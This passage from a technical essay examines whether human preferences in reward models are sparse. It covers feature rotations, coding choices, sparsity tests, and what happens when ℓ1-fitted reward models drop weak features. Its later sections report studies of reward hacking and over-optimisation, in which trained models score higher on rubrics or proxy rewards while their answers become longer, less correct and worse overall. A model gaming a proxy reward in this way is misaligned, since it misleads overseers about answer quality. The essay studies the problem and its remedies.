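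No method of selection can separate length from detail if every long answer in the pool is detailed. The analyst would have to add new answers, for example by asking a language model to write a long answer with little content and a short one packed with specifics. Such pairs would reduce the correlation between length and detail, and a few hundred of them might be more useful than many thousands of ordinary ones. They would also be unusual in other ways. A long answer with little content is likely to be repetitive, and people who reject it may be objecting to the repetition.

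## Whether the right features can be found and sparsity tested

Even perfectly informative comparisons only show how someone weighs the features on a particular list, and a θ that is sparse over one list can be dense over another. Suppose a person cares about the first of four features and ignores the rest, so θ = (1, 0, 0, 0). Now replace the four features with four mixtures of them:

$$x' = Rx, \qquad R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

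The matrix R is a rotation, so it preserves lengths and angles. Applying R to the weights gives (½, ½, ½, ½). If two answers differ by (2, 0, 1, −1) on the old features, they differ by (1, 2, 1, 0) on the new ones, and the reward difference is 2 either way. The new weights give the same predictions as the old ones for every pair, but with four nonzero weights instead of one.

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, point out that any weight vector can be rotated into one with a single nonzero entry, or into one whose entries are all equal. Very few rotations give a sparse description, however, because after a random rotation the weights look like independent draws from a normal distribution, in which a few values seldom dominate. With 50 features, they put the chance of an approximately sparse result below 10⁻²¹. With 2,048 features, the 92 largest weights would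 typically account for only 26% of the squared length of θ.

Maximum likelihood gives the same predictions before and after a rotation. Adding a ridge penalty doesn't change this, because a rotation preserves the length of θ. An ℓ1 penalty does depend on the rotation, because the sum of absolute weights can change. It doubles in the example above and can rise 45-fold with 2,048 features. Anyone who uses an ℓ1 penalty is therefore assuming something about the features as well as about people.

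### A list that makes every preference sparse

The freedom to choose features can also make sparsity meaningless. If the reward itself is one of the features, θ has a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on all the others, whatever the person values. This doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed, because someone still has to learn how that feature depends on the text.

Assuming sparsity restricts θ only if the analyst fixes the features, or a limited set of alternatives, before seeing any comparisons. The earlier total of 88 bits, for 10 relevant features out of 1,000, assumes one list of 1,000 features fixed in advance. Trying 1,000 such lists and keeping the best adds only about 10 bits. But if the analyst can use any rotation of a list, θ can point in any direction, and the problem becomes as hard as the dense one.

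Features fixed in advance may still contain a lot of information about preferences. For example, an analyst could use as a feature the score from a reward model trained on other people's choices. If that score alone predicted a new group's choices, θ would be 1-sparse, and the analyst would need very few new comparisons. The result would show that the two groups have similar preferences, but those preferences could still depend on thousands of qualities.

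### The last layer, frozen and trained

Yao and colleagues froze all but the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, so the 2,048 numbers reaching that layer did not depend on the comparisons. This made sparsity a substantive assumption. It is less clear why preferences should be sparse in these particular coordinates, since earlier layers produce the numbers by adding vectors that can point in any direction.

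Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a reason to expect dense weights. They study the hypothesis that a model stores each feature as a direction, and that its internal state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose there are d features, at most a of them are active in any text, and a linear formula must be able to read each one. They prove that an internal state with a number of coordinates proportional to a² log d is enough, and that the minimum is not much lower. For a million features with 10 active at once, a² log d is about 1,400. Ignoring constants, 2,048 coordinates could therefore hold a million features, and nearly all of these features would have to lie along mixtures of coordinates.

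If someone cares about exactly one of those million features, their θ is 1-sparse over the features. But to read that feature from the model's internal state, the last layer needs a particular direction, which will usually have 2,048 nonzero entries. The 92 weights that survived the ℓ1 penalty therefore don't tell us how many qualities people care about, and the true number could be higher or lower.

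As a control, an analyst could randomly rotate the frozen features and refit both the ℓ1 and ridge models. The ridge predictions would stay the same. If the ℓ1 model became less accurate, the original coordinates must have suited people's preferences better than arbitrary ones. If it did equally well, its advantage over an unpenalised fit probably came from shrinking the weights.

Training the whole model lets the features change, and this can lower the penalty by rotating them until the reward lies along a single coordinate. If θ started with 2,048 equal weights, that rotation would reduce the sum of absolute weights 45-fold without changing any prediction. A short training run probably rotates the features only part of the way, but zeros in the final weights could still come from training rather than from sparsity in people's preferences.

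### How recoding moves an estimate

Ordinary choices about how to code a variable can cause the same problem as rotating thousands of features. Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed three economics studies of whether abortion reduced crime, whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers, and whether moral values predict votes for Donald Trump. Each study estimated one effect while controlling for between 294 and 2,252 other variables, and each used a method that assumes only a few of those controls matter.

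The researchers then recoded the controls in ways that leave ordinary least-squares regression unchanged. For example, some columns were redundant, and an analyst has to decide which to drop. The table shows one result from each study, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect on | Ordinary regression | Sparse method, original coding | Sparse method, range over ways of dropping columns |
|---|---|---|---|
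| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Share of Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 |
| Votes for Trump in the primaries | −5.3 (2.7) | −7.8 (1.5) | −8.6 to −7.7 |

The crime estimates moved by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, depending on the type of crime, and the employment estimate by more than three. The voting estimates moved by half a standard error at most. Changing the value that the researchers subtracted from each variable before squaring it moved the crime estimates further and reversed the sign of two of the three.

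The choice of baseline category shows why this happens. Suppose 49 of 50 states have the same underlying crime rate and one is different. Only one state needs a nonzero weight if the baseline is one of the 49, but 49 states need one if the baseline is the unusual state. Sometimes no baseline makes the weights sparse, for example when an effect changes suddenly at age 40 and the feature list has an indicator for each age but none for "over 40".

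The same issues arise with comparison data. Suppose someone's reward falls in proportion to (L − 300)², where L is an answer's length in words. This expands to L² − 600L + 90,000, and the constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the preference needs one weight on L and another on L². If the analyst instead measures length as the difference from 300 words, only the squared term needs a weight.

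Comparisons determine the weights of a categorical feature only up to a constant. If every answer has one of five formats, for example, the five indicator differences add up to zero in every pair, so adding the same constant to all five weights doesn't change the predicted preferences. An ℓ1 penalty chooses the constant that makes the median weight zero, which works well if people like most formats equally.

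Kolesár and colleagues expect the choice of coding to matter less for prediction, because average accuracy can hold up even when individual predictions change, and a test sample shows how well a method works. A company that only wants to rank answers can therefore compare codings on unseen pairs. Someone who reads θ as a description of human values can't check the weights this way, because two codings may predict equally well but imply different values.

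### Two tests of sparsity

Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests, both for data with fewer variables than observations. The Hausman test compares a sparse estimate of one effect with the ordinary least-squares estimate. If the sparsity assumption is right, both estimates are accurate apart from chance, and the sparse one is more precise. The test rejects sparsity when the gap between them is larger than their difference in precision can explain. With one control for every five observations and errors of constant variance, the gap's standard deviation is half the sparse estimate's standard error, so a gap about as large as that standard error is enough to reject sparsity at the 5% level.

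The residual test compares how closely the two methods fit the data. Least squares always fits better because it uses every variable to fit some of the noise. If θ is sparse enough, fitting noise should explain nearly all of its advantage. With 1,000 variables, 5,000 observations and noise with a variance of 1, the two sums of squared residuals should then differ by about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 40. The test would reject sparsity if the difference exceeded 1,066.

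At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. For five of the seven, the researchers found no coding that passed every test. But most of the rejections concern how the variable of interest depends on the controls. The equation that predicts the outcome is the closest equivalent of θ, and with the original coding, the residual test rejected sparsity in that equation for only two of the seven outcomes.

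The tests also define sparsity strictly, requiring k to be small compared with √d/log d, which is about 6 for 2,048 features. Accurate prediction only requires k to be small compared with d/log d, which is about 270. A θ with 92 nonzero weights could therefore fail these tests and still be sparse enough for an ℓ1 penalty to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

The residual test is fairly easy to adapt to comparisons:

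1. Choose the features in advance, use an ℓ1 penalty to select some of them, and refit those without a penalty.
2. Fit all the features without a penalty, and measure how much this raises the log-likelihood of the replies.
3. Generate artificial replies to the same pairs from the sparse model, and repeat the first two steps on them many times.
4. Reject the sparse model if the improvement on the real replies exceeds 95% of the simulated improvements.

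Simulation avoids the textbook distribution for such improvements, which becomes inaccurate when d is a large fraction of n. It also makes the test less strict, because the simulated θ has as many nonzero weights as the analyst's sparse model. If the same people answer many questions, the simulation must include their differences, or the test will reject too often.

The fit to all the features needs more comparisons than the model can fit perfectly. A model with 2,048 features could usually fit random replies perfectly up to about 4,096 comparisons, and predictable replies raise that threshold. The frozen-model experiment had too few comparisons, but the full rm-static dataset has far more than 4,096. Rejecting sparsity would still not prove that people care about many things, because a missing feature can also make the best-fitting θ dense.

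### The effective number of features

A test gives a yes or no answer, but θ may have a few large weights and many tiny ones. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, measures sparsity on a continuous scale:

$$s = \frac{\left(\sum_j |\theta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

If k weights are equal and the rest are zero, s equals k. Adding very small weights barely changes s, and multiplying every weight by the same nonzero number does not change it.

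| Weights over 2,048 features | Nonzero weights | Effective number, s |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 2,048 | 41 |
| 92 equal weights | 92 | 92 |
| A random direction | 2,048 | about 1,300 |
| All equal | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Lopes shows that s plays the same role in recovery as k. With exact numerical measurements, the relative error of a standard ℓ1 method is at most of order √(s log(ed/n)/n), where e ≈ 2.718. A matching lower bound applies to any method whose estimate scales with the signal. If we treat the effects that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment as weights, s is between 10 and 19 for 31 named features. Those weights are only moderately sparse, and a different list of features would change the figure.

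Calculating s from an estimated θ is unreliable. An unpenalised fit adds noise to every weight, which makes s too high, while an ℓ1 penalty removes small weights and can make s too low. Lopes instead estimates the two sums in s directly. The typical size of θ·x is proportional to the sum of absolute weights when the entries of x are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and to the length of θ when they are drawn independently from a normal distribution. One set of measurements of each kind is enough, and the relative error shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of features.

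This method needs values of θ·x that are exact apart from noise with a known distribution, but human comparisons give only signs, some of them wrong. Even without errors, half the signs would be positive for any θ, so their proportion would not reveal the size of the weights. Adding a known offset, such as a price, would help. With standard Cauchy measurements and an offset of 1, 75% positive signs would mean that the absolute weights sum to 1. The analyst would still have to correct for human error and find pairs of answers whose features differ by Cauchy-distributed amounts. No real pair is likely to fit, because among 2,048 independent Cauchy differences, the largest is typically more than a thousand times the median size.

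Ordinary data can't replace the random measurements when comparisons are scarce. Lopes proves that for any fixed set of fewer than d measurements, and any fixed way of calculating s from them, the estimate has a large relative error for some signal, even without noise. When there are more comparisons than features, the likelihood test above is more practical.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

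Sparse autoencoders provide long lists of candidate features without using anyone's preferences, so the lists can be fixed in advance. Their main weakness, which comes from how they are trained, is that a general feature may not activate in some of the cases it appears to cover, because a narrower feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this problem, called absorption, in hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models. It also reports that larger autoencoders split general features into narrower ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry".

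Suppose a list of features contains "polite" and "apologises", and every apology is polite. The autoencoder could represent an apology by activating both features, or it could build politeness into "apologises" and leave "polite" inactive. The second option, called absorption, describes the text equally well with one fewer active feature, so training for sparsity favours it. The forum post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* outlines a proof for a simplified autoencoder. Another post, *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, reports that absorption also occurred when features overlapped imperfectly, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Forcing the autoencoder to use the same weights for reading and writing each feature prevented absorption in these small models.

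Absorption can turn a sparse preference into a dense one. Someone who values only politeness should have one nonzero weight. If 20 narrower features have absorbed parts of the politeness feature, the same preference needs 21 nonzero weights. An ℓ1 penalty will probably drop the rarest of the narrower features, and the reward model will then ignore politeness in the cases they cover. The remaining weights are also easy to misread, because a positive weight on "apologises" looks like a taste for apologies rather than for politeness.

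A method can also produce readable features when it has found nothing of interest. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions.

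For preferences, the natural check is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network and measure how well its features predict choices. They would probably do better than chance, because even a random network preserves some information about which words an answer contains. Only the improvement over that baseline would be evidence that the trained features capture something people care about. In SparseRM, random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, which suggests that such baselines are needed.

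### Features from single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in a vision model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

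In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that most neurons can be understood directly. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that come to detect related things during training, such as one that expanded from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

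Individual neurons are a less arbitrary choice of feature than the last-layer coordinates. A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Neurons also exist before anyone collects a comparison.

θ can be sparse over neurons, though, only if each quality that people value involves few of them. Cammarata instead estimated how many functions each neuron has. If 200 neurons all respond to politeness and nothing else, every neuron is easy to understand, but a preference for politeness may need 200 weights. Facts seem to be spread across many neurons in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they usually had to change many neurons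 to make the model get a fact wrong.

Evidence that few neurons matter at once doesn't settle the question either, because it describes sparsity in the measurements x, not in θ. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons, which the model uses only for certain inputs, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

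The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. That number isn't a serious obstacle if few of them matter, because the number of bits needed grows slowly with the number of neurons. The correlation between neurons with similar functions is more of a problem. An analyst must also reduce each neuron's activity over hundreds of tokens to one number per answer, and the average and the maximum give different features.

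Detecting harmful text is the closest available test of whether a few chosen neurons can replace a trained scorer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by their apparent meaning, without labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than trained classifiers. Neurons chosen this way could therefore be a good starting list of features for a reward model, though their meanings alone don't seem to provide the best weights.

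### Features that people name

People can also write the list of features themselves. Named features such as warmth, accuracy and length are easy to fix in advance, and anyone can understand the resulting weights. But the controls in the three economic studies also had names, and recoding them still changed the estimates. Everyday features can be recoded too. Suppose someone wants as much detail as possible in as few words as possible, and we measure detail and length on a logarithmic scale. The weights are then −1 for length and 1 for detail. If we replace detail with density, meaning detail minus length, the weights become 0 for length and 1 for density.

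Errors in measuring the named features can also create false weights. Suppose a person values only warmth, which correlates with politeness at 0.6. A language model measures politeness perfectly, but 30% of the variation in its warmth scores is noise. In a linear regression, the true weights of 1 and 0 become 0.60 and 0.24, because politeness provides some of the information missing from the warmth scores. More comparisons would not correct this. With hundreds of related qualities, the same error could make a sparse preference look dense.

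The greater risk is that the list of features leaves out something important. An analyst can reduce this risk by combining named features with those from autoencoders or neurons, but the list may then contain several near-duplicates of one feature, such as politeness. To interpret the weights, the analyst would do better to group the near-duplicates before fitting and report one combined weight for each group.

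## What goes wrong when preferences are not sparse

Suppose an analyst fits a sparse θ, but the person's true θ has a few large weights and many small ones. The small weights make θ harder to estimate. If the fit drops them, the reward model leaves out the corresponding qualities, and training can push a chatbot to sacrifice those qualities for the ones it includes.

### The price of approximate sparsity

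Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals*, show how much harder estimation becomes. They study weight vectors of length one whose absolute weights sum to at most √k. Every weight may be nonzero, but the effective number of features, in Lopes's sense, is at most k. Earlier methods had a worst-case distance from θ that shrinks as (k/n)^(1/3), and nobody knew whether a method could reach k/n, the rate for exactly sparse vectors. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on (k/n)^(1/3) by more than logarithmic factors.

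If k/n is 0.001, the error is about 0.1 for approximately sparse weights and 0.001 for exactly sparse ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons in the first case and twice as many in the second.

The proof constructs two weight vectors that are far apart but give identical answers to every question asked. The first puts all its weight on one strong feature, and the second adds small weights on many weak features. These small weights can change an answer only on close questions, where the items barely differ on the strong feature, because their combined effect is too small to matter elsewhere. If there are more weak features than close questions, we can choose the small weights so that their effects cancel on every close question.

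For example, take k = 10 and 10,000 error-free questions whose feature differences are independent and normally distributed. We can spread weights with a combined length of 0.05 over 1,870 weak features without exceeding the limit of √10. The strong feature differs by less than 0.225 in about 1,780 of the questions, and with 1,870 weak features we can choose weights that cancel on all of those. On any other question, the weak features would have to add up to at least 4.5 times their typical total to change the reply, which probably won't happen once in 10,000 questions. Both vectors then produce the same replies, so every method returns the same estimate for both. Since the vectors are 0.05 apart, that estimate is off by at least 0.025, or 25 times k/n, for one of them.

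The cube root comes from the same balance. Weak weights with a combined length of r can spread over about k/r² features, and about nr questions are close enough for those weights to affect the answer. Setting k/r² equal to nr gives r = (k/n)^(1/3).

Chen and colleagues also cover the cases between exact sparsity (q = 0) and the case above (q = 1) by limiting the sum of |θⱼ|^q. The second column of the table shows roughly how fast the weights must fall when sorted by size.

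| q | Size of the j-th largest weight | Error rate | Error at k/n = 0.001 | Comparisons needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero after the first k | k/n | 0.001 | 2 times as many |
| 1/2 | 1/j² | (k/n)^0.6 | 0.016 | 3.2 times as many |
| 1 | 1/j | (k/n)^(1/3) | 0.1 | 8 times as many |

As the weights become less sparse, the cube-root formula eventually exceeds d/n, the error rate with no sparsity at all. The best achievable rate is the smaller of the two:

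$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/3},\; \frac{d}{n}\right\}$$

With d = 2,048 and k = 92, the two are equal at about 9,700 comparisons. Beyond that point, knowing that θ is approximately sparse does not improve the worst-case rate, though exact sparsity would still improve it by a factor of 22.

If a table of preference weights is only approximately low-rank, the error again shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of measurements. However, each measurement in that theorem combines entries from the whole table, while a real comparison involves only one person's row.

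All these results assume error-free replies and the worst possible θ. The proof chooses weights that exploit questions already fixed, but a real person's weights don't depend on what the analyst asks. The two vectors in the example would disagree on about 160 of 10,000 random pairs, so only a very unlucky θ would make them agree on every pair.

Human error narrows the gap between exactly and approximately sparse preferences by making the exactly sparse case worse. Under the slow rate that Yao and colleagues proved for the ℓ1 penalty, the estimate's distance from θ shrinks as (k/n)^(1/4) when θ is approximately sparse and the features are uncorrelated, and as (k/n)^(1/2) when θ is exactly sparse. At k/n = 0.001, these are 0.18 and 0.03, a sixfold difference instead of a hundredfold one.

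### What an ℓ1 penalty does to the weights

When features are uncorrelated and equally variable, an ℓ1 penalty shrinks every weight by roughly the same amount and sets any smaller weight to zero. If that amount is 0.2, a weight of 1 becomes 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.

When comparisons are scarce, the penalty has to stay strong enough to exclude chance associations. Suppose there are 2,048 features, each differing by about 1 between answers, and the total difference in value is typically about 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a weight of 1 stands out from the strongest chance associations after about 90 comparisons. A weight of 0.1 needs about 9,000, because the number of comparisons required is proportional to the inverse square of the weight. With a number of comparisons between these two, the fit finds the large weights and misses most of the small ones.

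An ℓ1 fit also selects features that don't matter, even under favourable conditions. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 numerical measurements with 1,000 independent features. They gave 200 features a weight of 4, far above the noise, and the rest a weight of zero. Ranking the features by ordinary least squares put the 200 relevant ones first. As they gradually lowered an ℓ1 penalty, features entered the fit one by one. Over 100 runs, the first irrelevant feature entered after only 32 relevant ones on average. By the time all 200 relevant features were in, about 15% of the selected features were irrelevant.

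Shrinkage causes this, as it did when length stood in for warmth and detail. The part of each relevant feature's effect that it leaves unexplained acts as extra noise. Once N relevant features are in the fit, the chance association between an irrelevant feature and this noise is typically

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{N}{n-N}}$$

where β is the penalty. An irrelevant feature enters if its association exceeds β. With N = 200 and n = 1,010, the typical association is half of β, so a feature needs to be about two standard deviations out. That should happen to 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant features, or 35 of them, and 35 out of 235 selected features is the 15% that the simulations found.

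There is less of this noise when fewer features are relevant. According to Su and colleagues, an ℓ1 penalty can separate relevant from irrelevant features if the relevant ones have strong effects and there are far fewer than n/(2 log d) of them, where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features. For 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, that limit is about 52, and it is probably lower for human replies. In Yao and colleagues' experiment of that size, the penalty kept about 92 weights. If fewer than 52 features matter, at least 40 of the 92 are false. If more than 52 matter, false features are likely to enter the model early. In both cases, the features that remain are not a reliable list of what people value.

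Some of these problems have known fixes. Refitting the selected features without a penalty undoes the shrinkage, but it keeps any false features and doesn't recover missing ones. Su and colleagues prove that an ℓ0 penalty, which penalizes the number of nonzero weights, can separate relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the relevant weights are large and equal. They expect the same of penalties that level off for large weights, such as SCAD and MC+. None of these methods helps much with weights too small to detect individually from the data.

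### Fifty small weights that add up

Suppose how much a person values an answer depends on two strong features with a weight of 1 each and fifty weak features with a weight of 0.1 each. The strong features might be directness and clear formatting, and the weak ones might include admitting doubt or getting a date right. Suppose also that the differences in these features between two answers are independent, each with a variance of 1.

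The two strong features contribute 2 to the variance of the difference in value and the weak ones contribute 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the strong ones account for 80% of the variance. If the differences are normally distributed, a reward model with only those two features picks the better answer in 85% of pairs, about as often as the typical annotator does.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on this reward model, and each unit of value gained through the strong features lowers every weak feature by 0.3. For each unit gained, the weak features lose 50 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.5 units of value, so the net change is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The reward model's score rises by 1 even though the value of the answers falls by 0.5.

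The company could not have detected this trade-off from the comparisons, because the features were independent in the answers people compared. The trade-off appears only when training pushes the strong features beyond their usual range and they start to compete with the weak ones for something limited, such as answer length.

The damage also depends on the weak features falling together. If each one moved by 0.3 in a random direction, their effects would mostly cancel. The total would typically be about 0.2, and the chatbot would still improve by about 0.8. If the weak features didn't move, ignoring them would do very little harm. A chatbot that could change its features freely, up to a fixed total distance, would achieve 89% of the possible gain by changing only the two strong ones.

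### When ignoring a feature must do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of trade-off in general. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are too limited to increase them all. A machine maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. If the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

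This may still leave the person better off. The main theorem shows that it can't if, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The person's value then eventually falls to any given level, however low, as long as an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example, if value and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum, and the value each attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks steadily towards zero as the attribute grows.

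Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. A proxy that rewards only revenue and engagement first moves the system towards 5 for all four, the best possible state, with a total of 20. If optimization continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end at 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

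A linear reward doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition if each unit gained lowers the weak features by a constant amount. In the example with fifty weak features, training does harm from the first step if each unit gained lowers every weak feature by more than 0.2, and helps indefinitely if it lowers them by less. Value rises and then falls if each further unit gained lowers the weak features by more than the last. Suppose that after g units of gain, each weak feature has fallen by 0.05g². The net change is then g − 0.25g², which peaks at +1 when g = 2, returns to zero at g = 4, and reaches −3 at g = 6, while the reward model's score rises steadily.

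Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy is safe for small changes if it contains the features that bring the most value per unit of resources and the machine wastes no resources. A sparse fit may miss those features because it selects by weight. If raising a strong feature by one unit lowers each of fifty weak features by 0.3, that unit uses as many resources as 15 units of weak features. Per unit of resources, the strong features then bring 0.07 of value and the weak ones 0.1, so the proxy should contain the weak features. We can learn the weights from comparisons, but not how many resources each feature uses.

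### Over-optimisation in experiments

Training on a reward model often makes answers better at first and then worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and usually study it with a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's judgments of pairs of answers, then train a chatbot on the smaller model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the chatbot's divergence from its starting point and later stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

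The closest real counterpart to the omitted weights comes from training on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with a weight for each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A second model checked which criteria each answer met. Three leading language models then compared the answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

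| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

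This closely resembles the example with fifty weak features, but not exactly. People wrote or generated these criteria in advance, so no ℓ1 penalty dropped anything. The judges were language models, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is only a correlation. The same trained model also kept improving on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, although those criteria also mostly reward what an answer contains.

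Adding up criteria can cause harm even when the list includes the important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Trained models covered more points, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physician-written criteria not used in training. The paper proposes grouping the criteria into dimensions that must all be satisfied at once. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined affected the decline. Linear rewards in general have this problem, whether θ is sparse or dense.

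A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor predictor of how well it will train a writer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories and used them to train writers, which a 32-billion-parameter gold model then rated. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced writers with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. By the end of training, the writers' ratings had fallen from their peaks by an average of 60 Elo points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

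The gold model also answers directly, so it may favour writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story by the writer trained with a direct judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is therefore uncertain, but the declines from the peak are still a reason not to approve a two-feature reward model just because it is right 85% of the time.

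### Keeping the small weights

The simplest remedy is a penalty that doesn't set weights to zero. The next table gives rough figures for the example with 52 features, after 1,000 Bradley–Terry comparisons. The last column shows each fit's prediction for the harmful shift, whose true effect is −0.5. The ℓ1 penalty is just strong enough to exclude chance associations.

| Fit | Squared error in θ | Predicted effect of the shift |
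|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 0.6 | +0.7 |
| The two strong features only, refitted | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| No penalty | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ridge penalty on every weight | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Ridge penalty on the weak features only | 0.2 | about 0 |

The fits that keep the weak features do better because many small effects can be easy to measure together. After 1,000 comparisons, each weak weight is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, so few of them can be distinguished from zero individually. Their combined effect on the harmful shift is 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.2, which is clearly different from zero. An ℓ1 penalty applies to each weight separately, so it drops weak features despite the strong evidence for their combined effect.

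The last row shows that the most accurate estimate of θ isn't always the safest. A ridge penalty on the weak features reduces the overall error by shrinking their estimated weights, but it also shrinks the sum of those weights, so the harmful shift looks neutral. Shrinking the weights towards their average instead of zero would avoid this, if the analyst codes the features so that more of each is better.

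An analyst who tuned the ℓ1 penalty for accuracy on unseen pairs would probably choose a smaller penalty here and keep more of the weak features. The elastic net, which combines ℓ1 and ridge penalties, is a reasonable default when the sparsity of θ is unknown, because tuning can move it towards pure ℓ1 or pure ridge.

### Asking people again

Comparisons aimed at the dropped features can expose the problem quickly. The analyst could collect pairs of answers that tie on the strong features and differ by 0.3 on all the weak ones. If the dropped features don't matter, people will choose each answer half the time. In the example, they would choose the answer with more of the weak features 82% of the time. About 20 comparisons would be enough to tell these cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Working out which of the fifty features matter would take far more comparisons.

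A company that doesn't know which features it has dropped can compare the chatbot's answers from before and after training. The true reward difference of −0.5 means that people would choose the new answers 38% of the time, whereas a two-feature model's predicted gain of 0.9 implies 71%. Again, a couple of dozen comparisons would reveal the difference. A real test would need more because the effect varies between questions. The test fails if the annotators also overlook the weak features, such as the accuracy of dates, since few readers check every date.

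Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why such checks should be regular. Every step improves the outcome until the most valuable attributes are all equally valuable, provided that the person replaces the proxy often enough, always choosing the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resources, and that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world much between updates. If the machine can also hold every ignored attribute still, updating the proxy to contain the most and least valuable attributes at each step leads to the best possible state. The person has to know which attributes those are, and a sparse fit may lack that information.

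### Pessimism and limits on training

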